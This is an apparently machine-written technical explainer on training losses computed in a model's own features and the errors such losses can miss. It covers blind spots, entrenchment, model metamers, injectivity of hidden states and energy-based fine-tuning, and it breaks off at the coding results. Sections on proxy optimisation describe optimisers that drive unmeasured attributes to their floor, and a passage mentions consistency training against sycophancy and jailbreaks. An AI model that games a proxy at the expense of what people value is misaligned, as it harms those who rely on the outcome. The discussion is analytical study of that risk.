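# Training losses measured in a model's own features, and the errors they can miss

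## What it means to measure a training loss in a model's own features

A neural network learns by reducing a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's output departs from what its developers want. Most losses compare the output directly with a correct one, word by word or pixel by pixel. Some training methods instead compare the vectors of numbers that a network computes internally when it processes them. Under such a loss, two sentences or images count as close if the network represents them similarly. This network is often the model being trained or a copy of it, so the model's output is measured using features it has already learned.

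Image researchers were using losses of this kind by 2016, with vectors from a separate image classifier. *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss* (Lin and Yang, 2024) replaced the classifier with a copy of the image generator itself, and several groups applied related methods to language models in 2025 and 2026. Reported results are often good, but training on a loss measured in the model's own features may strengthen biases the model already has, and may leave uncorrected any error that the features do not encode.

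### From text to hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding text. Each layer's output for one position in the text is a *hidden state*, also called an *activation* or *representation*. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a trajectory in which tokens enter a continuous space, move through it layer by layer, and return as probabilities for the next token.

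The return step is a single matrix multiplication. If $h^{(L)}_t$ is the last layer's hidden state from which the model predicts token $t$, a matrix $W$ (the output head) turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h^{(L)}_t\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\theta$ is the model's weights. For a sense of scale, Qwen3-4B, which *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses in some experiments, has 36 layers, 2,560 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens.

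Those 2,560 numbers end up encoding whatever helped the model predict text, without any engineer deciding what they stand for. They can encode quite abstract properties. For example, in *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called *probes* to estimate from hidden states how likely a factual claim in a model's answer is to be false.

### Losses on outputs

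The *gradient* of a loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimiser repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If a change in the output leaves the loss the same, as can happen with a feature loss, the gradient does not push the weights toward or away from that change.

The standard loss for text is *cross-entropy* against a reference text $y$:

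$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives the reference's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. Only the probability of the reference's exact tokens counts, so giving probability to a paraphrase with the same meaning doesn't lower the loss.

A different kind of output loss starts from a checked answer. The model writes a whole solution, a program runs unit tests on it or compares the final number with an answer key, and a reward $r$ comes back, often just 1 or 0. Calculus offers no derivative of a unit test, so developers use a *policy gradient*, which needs only the reward and the model's own probabilities:

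$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

In practice, the model samples several answers. The update then raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Developers often add a *KL penalty* to keep such training from changing the model too much. This term in the loss measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before training. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the penalty as a standard way to constrain updates in alignment training.

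### The general form of a feature loss

A loss on features needs a *feature map* $\phi$, which turns an output $\hat{y}$ into a vector, a target vector $\tau$, and a distance $d$ between them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\phi(\hat{y}),\, \tau\big)\big]$$

The distance is usually the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) gave the version that image researchers know best in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*. They ran the generated and target images through VGG-16, a network that others had trained to classify photographs, and took the squared distance between their activations at a chosen layer, divided by the number of activations. In some later methods, the network is given a prompt or a fixed text instead of a new output, but the distance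 is calculated the same way.

Methods differ first in which network's features they use. Johnson and colleagues took features from another network. Lin and Yang used a *frozen copy*, a duplicate of the model whose weights do not change during training. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen copy, in an energy-based fine-tuning method that matches the average features of a language model's continuations to those of real text. *Live features* come from the model while training is changing it, so the model can lower the loss by changing how it represents an output without improving the output. If both sides of the comparison use live features, a network that computes the same vector for every input has a loss of zero.

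A *stop-gradient* partly blocks that shortcut. It treats one side of the comparison as a constant, so the optimiser moves only the other side. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-gradient in activation consistency training, which moves a model's activations on a manipulative prompt toward the initial model's activations on a clean version of the same prompt.

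The source of the target varies too. It can be real data, as in Lin and Yang's work, or the model's own computation, as in activation consistency training. Penalties on *representation drift* also take their target from a model. *Safety Anchor* (2026) defines drift as the distance between the hidden states of the model in training and those of a frozen, safety-trained reference model. The target can instead come from outside labels. Prasad and colleagues had a separate language model with web search label claims as supported or false, and trained their probes to predict those labels.

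Finally, the training signal can reach the weights either as a gradient through the features or as a reward. An image is a grid of continuous numbers, so the chain rule carries the gradient from the distance back through the feature network and the image to the generator. Sampling a token is a discrete choice with no derivative, so this does not work for newly written text. Jelassi and colleagues therefore convert closeness in feature space into a reward and apply a policy gradient. A gradient through the features gives the optimiser the direction in which to change an output so that its features match, whether or not the output gets better. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, warn that optimising feature similarity alone typically produces high-frequency artefacts, because each natural image shares its feature vector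 with many unnatural ones. A reward gives only one number per sampled output, which probably makes it harder to find outputs that match in features without being better, but does not rule them out.

| Method | Source | Features | Target | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss | Johnson and colleagues | Another, fixed network | A real image | Gradient through the features |
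| Self-perceptual loss | Lin and Yang | Frozen copy | A real image | Gradient through the features |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Jelassi and colleagues | Frozen copy | Real text | Reward only |
| Activation consistency training | Irpan and colleagues | Live model | Initial model's activations on the clean prompt | Gradient through the features |
| Drift penalty | *Safety Anchor* | Live model | Frozen reference's hidden states on the same input | Gradient through the features |
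| Hidden-state distillation | Yang and colleagues | Live model | A teacher's hidden states on the same text | Gradient through the features |
| Probe reward | Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | Outside labels, by way of a probe | Reward only |
| Self-distillation | Hübotter and colleagues | None: output probabilities | The same model with extra information | Gradient through the probabilities |

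Self-distillation, in the last row, fits the scheme only loosely. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts a problem and receives feedback such as an error message. The same model then rescores every token of its attempt with the feedback in its prompt. The loss is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities without the feedback and those with it. A stop-gradient is applied to the probabilities with feedback, because training could otherwise move them toward the ones without it and teach the model to ignore the feedback.

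Like most self-distillation methods, this procedure does not compare hidden states. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) tabulates five representative self-distillation methods, all of which match output probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe their method as the first to match hidden states for a student that learns on text it generated itself. They argue that output matching discards information, because hidden states can differ a lot along some directions while the next-token probabilities barely change. Self-distillation still belongs with the feature losses because the model itself computes the target.

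### Why developers use such losses

One attraction of these losses is dense feedback. A pass-or-fail reward is a single number for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Hübotter and colleagues point out that learning stalls when every attempt in a group fails, because each attempt's reward then equals the group average. A feature vector holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and self-distillation scores each token separately.

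Another reason to use a model's own features is that many tasks have no verifier. Jelassi and colleagues trained on raw code from GitHub, which had no correctness signal. Checking factual claims is possible but slow, and Prasad and colleagues put the cost of their probes at roughly a ninetieth of the grader's, per correction scored. Neither method is entirely label-free, though. Energy-based fine-tuning still requires reference texts, and the grader has to produce labels before the probes can replace it.

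The third reason is to compare images by meaning. Johnson and colleagues point out that when an image is shifted by a single pixel, a person sees no difference, but a pixel-by-pixel loss between the original and the shifted copy can be large. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a pattern of black and white stripes shifted by one stripe width, so that every pixel is wrong. A plain grey image has half the error of the shifted stripes, although it contains no stripes.

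There is good evidence that features measure similarity between images better than older methods do. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) tested both against a large set of human judgments and found that network features agreed with people far more often, across different architectures and kinds of training. The case for text is less settled, because next-token prediction places no explicit constraint on the geometry of a language model's hidden states, as Yu and colleagues note. Whether a short distance between two hidden states means a small difference in meaning therefore has to be tested case by case.

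### Blindness and entrenchment

Suppose a model summarises a doctor's letter and writes 50 mg where the letter has 5 mg. The correct and incorrect summaries may have nearly the same feature vector. The loss is then nearly the same for both, so training does little to correct the dose. This is a *blind spot*, a difference between outputs that matters to people but changes the feature-space loss little or not at all. Johnson and colleagues show a mild version in images. When they reconstructed images by matching VGG-16's higher layers, the results kept the content and layout but not the colour, texture and exact shape.

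Suppose a model writes "she" for nearly every nurse, and its developers train it on targets it produced itself. The targets carry the same habit, and training may strengthen it. *Entrenchment* is training that makes an existing bias or fault more frequent or harder to remove. Jelassi and colleagues raise a related concern that rewards that use a model's own log-probabilities reinforce samples that were already likely.

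Output losses can also have this problem. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that a stronger KL penalty generally reduced the behavioural drift caused by fine-tuning by pulling the model back toward its starting point, whether the change was harmful or beneficial. Developers usually want the model to stay near its starting point, but if it already had a fault there, the penalty can entrench the fault by making it harder to train away.

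Blind spots and entrenchment can each occur without the other. A loss that ignores doses but takes its targets from real letters is blind to dose errors, but it doesn't train the model to make more of them. Self-distillation over the full vocabulary registers any shift in the next-token probabilities, including between "he" and "she", but it can still pass on a bias that is in the target. The two problems also require different experiments. To look for a blind spot, a researcher can plant a known error in an output and measure how much the loss changes, without any training. To detect entrenchment, a researcher has to compare the model before and after training, measuring how often the fault appears and how much further training it takes to remove.

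## Which errors a feature-space loss cannot detect

A feature-space loss can miss an error in three ways, each needing a different remedy. First, the right and wrong outputs may have identical features. Second, their features may differ too slightly to change the loss much. Third, each wrong output may have clearly different features, but the average over many outputs may still match the correct average. A 2025 theorem shows that different texts almost never have identical hidden states in a language model, but it does not limit how small the differences can be or rule out that they cancel in an average.

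### Errors the features do not encode

Take an output made of three numbers, and a feature map that adds two of them together:

$$\phi(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_3)$$

The outputs (5, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 1) both have the features (5, 1), so every loss computed from those features is the same for both. This remains true if a developer changes the target, replaces the squared distance with another distance, or trains a large probe on the features.

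Information theory has a general version of this, the *data-processing inequality*. If $Y$ is the output, $Z = \phi(Y)$ its features and $S$ any score computed from $Z$, then

$$I(Y; S) \le I(Y; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Further processing can lose information about the output but cannot restore it.

Likewise, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that if two inputs have the same representation at one layer of a feedforward network, no later layer can recover the difference. Adding features from an earlier layer can therefore help the loss detect errors it missed, while adding features from a later layer usually can't. Transformers are a partial exception when the features come from one position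 in the text, because later layers bring in information from other positions.

For continuous outputs such as images, we can count the blind directions, which are the independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features the same. If the input has $d$ numbers, and the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to those numbers has rank $r$, there are $d - r$ blind directions. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts them for networks that process graphs. In the example above, $d = 3$ and $r = 2$, and the single blind direction is to raise $x_1$ while lowering $x_2$ by the same amount. A colour image 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 numbers, so if the feature vector has 2,048 entries, at least 148,480 directions are blind. The count doesn't show whether a person would notice a change along any of them.

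If a loss cannot separate two outputs, something else has to decide how often the model produces each. Jelassi and colleagues derive the answer for a version of their feature-matching loss with a KL penalty toward a base model $q$. The optimal model is

$$p^*(y \mid c) = \frac{e^{-w_c^\top \phi_c(y)}\; q(y \mid c)}{Z_c}$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $w_c$ is a vector that depends on the prompt, and the number $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For two outputs with equal features the exponential factor is the same, so the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly what it was in the base model. If the base model wrote the right dose four times as often as the wrong one, and the features did not encode the dose, the trained model would do so too. That preserves the fault without making it relatively more frequent. Jelassi and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their experiments, so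 the formula describes an idealised variant.

### Errors that barely count

Now suppose the features do encode the error, but on a small scale. Let one feature have scale 1 and the other scale 0.01, so that errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the underlying quantities cost

$$\mathcal{L} = e_1^2 + (0.01\, e_2)^2$$

An error of 0.1 in the first quantity adds 0.01 to the loss, about eleven times as much as the 0.0009 added by an error of 3 in the second, which is thirty times larger. The gradients differ even more, at 0.2 for the small error and 0.0006 for the large one.

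Given unlimited time, gradient descent would remove both errors, since the loss reaches zero only when both are gone. But with a step size of 0.1, the error in the first quantity halves in about three steps, while the error in the second takes about 35,000 steps to halve. A training run would normally stop long before then, and random variation between batches could easily exceed so small a gradient. An underweighted error can therefore remain after training, just as an unencoded one can, although it is easier to fix because the features already encode the information.

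One remedy is *whitening*, which rescales the features so that every direction in which they vary has equal variance. Jelassi and colleagues offer a whitened version of their loss because some directions can otherwise dominate it. If the scales in the example reflect how much each feature varies, whitening multiplies the second feature by 100, and the error of 3 then adds 9 to the loss.

Whitening gives every direction in feature space equal variance, regardless of its importance. A direction with little variance may encode the dose in a medical summary, or it may encode nothing anyone cares about, and whitening enlarges both. Developers who want the dose to count more than the punctuation need outside information about which directions encode each.

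### Errors that disappear in an average

Some losses compare the average features of many outputs with the average features of real data. Suppose the real value is always 0, a model outputs +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and the feature is the number itself. Every output is wrong by 1, and so is its feature. But both averages are 0, so the loss and its gradient are also 0.

Adding the square of the number as a second feature solves this case, because the average square is 1 for the model and 0 for the real data. But the values ±1 have the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so a loss on the averages of these two features can't distinguish them. The Fréchet distance, which image researchers compute from the means and covariances of features, is also zero between them. Adding the fourth power would distinguish them, because its average is 1 for the values ±1 and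 3 for the normal distribution, but other pairs of distributions would still share all the averages up to the fourth power.

The theory of kernels settles when matching averages is enough. A *kernel* is the inner product of two feature vectors, $k(x, y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y) \rangle$. With it, the squared distance between the average features of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

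where $x, x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y, y'$ from $Q$. A kernel is *characteristic* if this distance is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ is characteristic, and its feature map has infinitely many entries. Between the values ±1 and the constant 0, it gives a squared distance of about 0.35. Between ±1 and the standard normal it gives about 0.04, which is above zero but could be hard to measure from a small batch of samples.

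In statistics, a scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution once the real outcome is known. A rule is *proper* if predicting the true distribution minimises the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other prediction does. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. The squared distance between a model's average features and the features of a real sample is always proper, but it is strictly proper only if different distributions always have different average features.

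A distribution over $N$ possible outputs has $N - 1$ free numbers, and matching $d$ feature averages fixes at most $d$ of them. If $d$ is smaller than $N - 1$ and every output has some probability, other distributions share exactly the same averages. When the output is a single token and there is one feature per token, there are enough features, and Jelassi and colleagues show that the true distribution is the unique minimum of the loss. But there are more than $10^{41}$ possible eight-token completions from a vocabulary of 151,000, while three hidden states of 2,560 numbers each supply only 7,680 averages. Jelassi and colleagues only hypothesise that their features are nearly rich enough to determine the distribution. Other distributions therefore match the averages, but this doesn't establish that a language model in training would end up at one.

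### What optimisation does to attributes it does not measure

Optimisation might damage the unmeasured part of an output, not just leave it unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this in a model where people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are finite, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum value $b_k$. An optimiser maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

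The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attribute missing from the proxy were still above its floor at the optimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources, and using them to increase a measured attribute would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been optimal.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Their total value is $x + y$, neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimiser that starts at $(3, 3)$ and maximises only $x$ ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, which lowers total value from 6 to about 4.25.

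The fact that the missing attributes hit their floors does not by itself show that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value eventually falls below any chosen level if some missing attribute can sink low enough and if, for any given amount, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

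Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may prevent the harm. For example, starting from (2, 2), the same optimiser raises total value from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every value function with a lower limit on how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do damage under those functions too. Both objections seem right, and neither affects the theorem about floors.

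A matching loss differs from these proxies because it has a target. Once the features match, a further sacrifice of $y$ gains nothing. Replacing Neth's proxy with a loss $(x - \tau)^2$ shows how much depends on the target $\tau$:

| Objective | Final $x$ | Final $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise $x$ | 4.25 | 0 |
| Match $x$ to 3.4 | 3.4 | Anything from 0 to 3.24 |
| Match $x$ to 4 | 4 | Anything from 0 to 2 |
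| Match $x$ to 5 | 4.25 | 0 |

With a target of 3.4, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) can leave $y$ unchanged. A target of 4 requires $y$ to fall to 2 or less. A target of 5 is unreachable, so the matching loss has the same optimum as the reward. The theorem therefore applies to matching losses only when the model cannot reach the target, which could happen when a small model has to match the hidden states of a much larger one. When the target is reachable, the unmeasured attribute can take any value within a range, and its final value depends on the starting point, the optimiser and any other terms in the loss.

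A reward read from a probe is closer to the top row, since a higher score is always better. Even then, the theorem applies only if the measured and unmeasured attributes compete for a limited resource, such as the length of an answer or the capacity of the model. Accuracy and politeness may hardly compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the optimiser holds all the missing attributes constant, because any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in real value. A penalty on drift from a reference model is a rough attempt at this, but it can hold constant only the attributes whose changes its drift measure detects.

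Even a proxy that measures every attribute people care about can fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, assuming that each proxy increases in every attribute. If the feasible set is bounded, then for each state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some of these proxies push the world toward that state, even if people value it very little. In one example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely.

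A reward that underweights an attribute is the counterpart of a loss that underweights an error. Suppose two attributes, $a$ and $b$, are equally valuable and the constraint is $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. Maximizing the reward $a + 0.01b$ gives $b \approx 0.01$, almost as low as if the reward omitted $b$. A milder mistake does less harm. If the true value is $2a + b$ and the reward is $a + 2b$, maximizing the reward still achieves 80% of the best possible value. Cross and colleagues prove that very bad proxies exist, but state that their proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

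### Inputs that match a network's features and look like noise

When a matching loss has a reachable target, the attributes it doesn't measure can still vary within some range. Researchers have studied how wide this range is for image and sound networks. Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations on a natural image at a chosen layer. They then kept the network's weights fixed and used gradient descent to change white noise until its activations at that layer matched those of the image. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the metamers of human vision, physically different colours that look the same.

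The procedure minimises the same kind of loss as training on features, but it changes the pixels directly instead of a generator's weights. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images match each other, and the network put it in the same class as the original.

About twenty people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers from early layers. For all ten standard image networks, recognition fell at later layers and came close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same pattern in a task with 793 possible words. Four image networks trained without labels also showed it, so training on category labels is unlikely to be the cause.

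The metamer experiment has two limits as evidence about training. First, the features match only approximately, with correlations close to 1, so the experiment can't distinguish features that don't encode a difference from features that encode it faintly. A loss would barely penalise the difference in either case. Second, the metamers were generated from white noise, whereas an image generator starts from its own outputs, and its architecture makes some images much easier to produce than others. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images, people recognised the metamers more often, though still far less often than natural images. Metamers therefore show which outputs give a low feature loss, but training may never come near most of them.

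*Adversarial training* narrows the range of errors that a feature-space loss misses. Developers repeatedly find small changes to an image that would alter the network's answer, and train the network to give the right answer anyway. People recognised metamers from these networks significantly more often, while training on random changes of the same size brought no comparable benefit. Late-layer metamers were still not fully recognisable for any network tested.

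A later experiment suggests that the improvement is uneven. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept the activation of one output unit high while changing the representation at some earlier layer as much as possible. This resembles a probe reward more than a matching loss, because it constrains only one number. When the search changed a deep layer instead of the pixels, the images for adversarially trained networks became harder for people and other networks to classify, while those for standard networks became easier. Adversarial training may therefore improve a network's handling of fine visual detail more than its handling of the abstract properties that deep layers encode.

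Using several networks also helps, because different networks often miss different errors. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on other networks, which mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from standard models. The other networks' accuracy closely tracked human accuracy. This is encouraging for checks with *held-out features*, which come from a network not used in training, because that network will often detect errors that the training network misses.

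In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), Lukas, Mueller and colleagues built metamers that matched several networks at once by switching between the networks every few steps. When they used four convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, other networks correctly classified an average of 42% of the late-layer metamers, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. Sets of transformers did not bring the same improvement. Transformers with adversarial training produced natural-looking images, but other networks classified them poorly. These scores measure recognition by networks, not people. They suggest that adding feature networks helps less when the networks share blind spots.

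### The proof that different texts have different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that language models almost surely do not have metamers of the same kind, with very different texts sharing one hidden state. A function is *injective* if different inputs always have different outputs. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position draws only on the text up to that point. If developers draw the initial weights from a continuous distribution and train for a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one any two different prompts within the context limit have different hidden states at their last token.

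The proof fixes two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and considers the squared distance between their last hidden states $r$ as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

The components of a transformer are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, provided the activation function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of landing in the zero-volume set. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a gradient step cannot map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so this probability remains zero after training.

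A search for counterexamples among 100,000 texts, which form about 5 billion pairs, found no two that shared a last-token state in any of the models tested. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. A search algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. A collision can be forced by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector, but the probability that ordinary training produces one is zero.

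*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that language models are not invertible in the strict sense. This is consistent with the theorem because the two results concern different kinds of input. If the input can be any list of vectors, many inputs may lead to the same output, and an input built to match a given output need not resemble the original. The theorem covers only sequences of real tokens, of which there are finitely many within the context limit. It therefore does not help with images, whose pixels vary continuously and usually far outnumber the features.

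For a single text, then, the theorem is a good answer to the worry that features fail to encode some errors. A summary with 50 mg and one with 5 mg have different last-token states, so if one matches the target, a loss on the whole state can't be exactly equal for both. The part of the proof about training assumes cross-entropy, but squared distance between features is also real-analytic, so the argument probably extends to feature losses. The theorem does not apply as stated if a developer keeps only some of the state's entries or rounds the features heavily.

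Injectivity only requires different texts to have different hidden states, which is a very weak requirement. Projecting the hidden states of any finite set of texts onto a single random direction also gives a different number for each text, with probability one, yet nobody would expect those numbers to make a good training loss. Injectivity doesn't set a minimum distance between two states or ensure that the distance reflects how serious an error is. Nikolaou and colleagues counted any distance above $10^{-6}$ as distinct, but two states $10^{-6}$ apart add only about $10^{-12}$ to a squared loss. The closest pair they found in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle one and 0.620 at the last. Their recovery algorithm reconstructs the text by running candidate tokens through the model and comparing hidden states at every position. Computing a squared distance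 involves no such search, so information that the algorithm can recover may still hardly affect the loss.

With live features, training may shrink the distance between the states of right and wrong outputs a thousandfold without making them equal, and the theorem holds throughout.

A loss on average features can miss errors even when the feature map is injective. Injectivity means that different texts have different features, but two different distributions of texts can still have the same average features. In the example with +1 and −1, the feature was the output itself, so the map was injective, and the averages still matched.

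## Fine-tuning language models to match feature averages

Energy-based fine-tuning trains a language model on a loss that compares only average features. Such a loss can in principle miss errors that cancel out in the average, but Jelassi and colleagues report that models trained this way write better code and translations and give real text a higher probability.

Energy-based fine-tuning addresses a mismatch between training and use in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adapts a model by minimising cross-entropy on reference texts. During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a reference text. In use, it continues text that it wrote itself, so an early mistake can lead to more. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs but needs something to score them, such as unit tests. Energy-based fine-tuning also trains on the model's own outputs, but needs only reference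 texts.

### From a text to a reward

Before training, developers make a frozen copy of the model. They run a context $c$ and a completion $y$ through the copy together and record the last token's hidden state at three layers, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network. They scale each vector to length one and join them into one vector, $\phi_c(y)$, with thousands of entries. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths because they expect early layers to hold low-level information, middle layers to hold meaning and structure, and the last layers to be biased toward predicting the next token.

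The contexts come from the training texts. In the coding runs, a new context ends every 8 tokens, so a text of 1,024 tokens yields 127 contexts. For each context, the model writes four completions of 8 tokens, and the next 8 tokens of the real text are the reference.

Ideally, the loss would compare the model's average features with the average over all real continuations of the same context:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}[\phi_c(\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi_c(y)]\big\|^2\Big]$$

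But a long context usually occurs only once in the data, with one continuation. The *conditional feature-matching loss* therefore puts that single continuation in place of the second average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CFM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,y}\Big[\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}[\phi_c(\hat y)] - \phi_c(y)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The two losses differ by the variance of the real continuations' features. The model doesn't affect this variance, so both losses have the same gradient. But if two continuations are equally likely and have features +1 and −1, a perfect model's average is 0. This is at distance 1 from either feature, so even a perfect model has a conditional loss of 1. The conditional losses that Jelassi and colleagues report can therefore be used to rank models, but they don't measure how far any model is from a perfect match.

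Each completion then earns a reward. Write $f_j$ for the features of completion $j$, $\tau$ for those of the real text, and $m_j$ for the average features of the model's other completions. The reward is

$$r_j = 2\, f_j \cdot \tau \;-\; 2\, f_j \cdot m_j$$

where the dot stands for the inner product.

The first part, the *alignment term*, is large when a completion's features resemble those of the real text. The second part, the *diversity term*, lowers the reward of a completion that resembles the model's other completions.

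Suppose there are two features, the real text has features (0.6, 0.8), and the model writes three completions:

| Completion | Features | Alignment | Diversity | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The baseline is an estimate of the reward computed only from the other completions, and subtracting it makes the update less noisy. The policy gradient then raises the probability of C and lowers the probabilities of A and B.

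If the model can write only these two kinds of text, training settles when 40% of its completions are like A and 60% are like C. Both kinds then receive an expected reward of 0.4, and the average features, (0.4, 0.6), are as close to the target as any mixture can get. Without the diversity term, C would always get a higher reward than A, and the model would end up writing only text like C.

### Whitening with four samples

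All the main runs use whitening. For each context, the method estimates how much the features vary around zero in each direction, using the model's own four completions:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top + f_3 f_3^\top + f_4 f_4^\top\big)$$

It then multiplies every feature vector by $(S^{\dagger})^{1/2}$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The feature vectors of the four completions span at most four of the thousands of dimensions. The pseudoinverse is zero in every direction where none of these vectors has a component, so whitening discards those directions. If the real text has a feature that all four completions lack, whitening removes it from the target.

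The unwhitened reward cannot use such a feature either, because it multiplies the real text's value by each completion's value, and each completion's value is zero. But the unwhitened loss still includes the gap, while whitening removes it.

Whitening greatly enlarges small differences within the directions that remain. Suppose two completions have features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and a real text has features (1, 0.1). The completions' rewards are 0.04 and 0 without whitening, and 2 and 0 with it. The whitened rewards would still be 2 and 0 if the second feature were ±0.001 instead of ±0.1. If that feature encodes a medicine's dose, a difference in dose that barely affected the reward before whitening determines it afterward, but the same would happen if the feature encoded spacing.

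Whitening from so few samples also changes what the diversity term measures. Jelassi and colleagues prove that whitening makes the distinct feature vectors perpendicular if they are linearly independent. The diversity term is then zero for any completion whose features differ from all the others', so two paraphrases count as no more alike than two unrelated texts, and only duplicates lower the reward.

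Four completions usually capture little of the real text's features, which makes the alignment term weak. Jelassi and colleagues strengthen it by rescaling its two vectors to length one. As a result, the squares of the alignment terms for four distinct completions always sum to 4, whether the completions capture nearly all of the real text's features or almost none. The reward therefore ranks the completions within a group but does not measure how good the group is as a whole.

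Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure does not minimise an explicit loss, because the update does not account for how the whitening matrix depends on the model. Their guarantee that the true distribution minimises the loss applies to the unwhitened version, but the main experiments use the whitened one.

### Results on code and translation

For coding, Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. They compared energy-based fine-tuning with SFT and with reinforcement learning that gives a reward when a program passes all its unit tests. They ran each method for two passes through the data.

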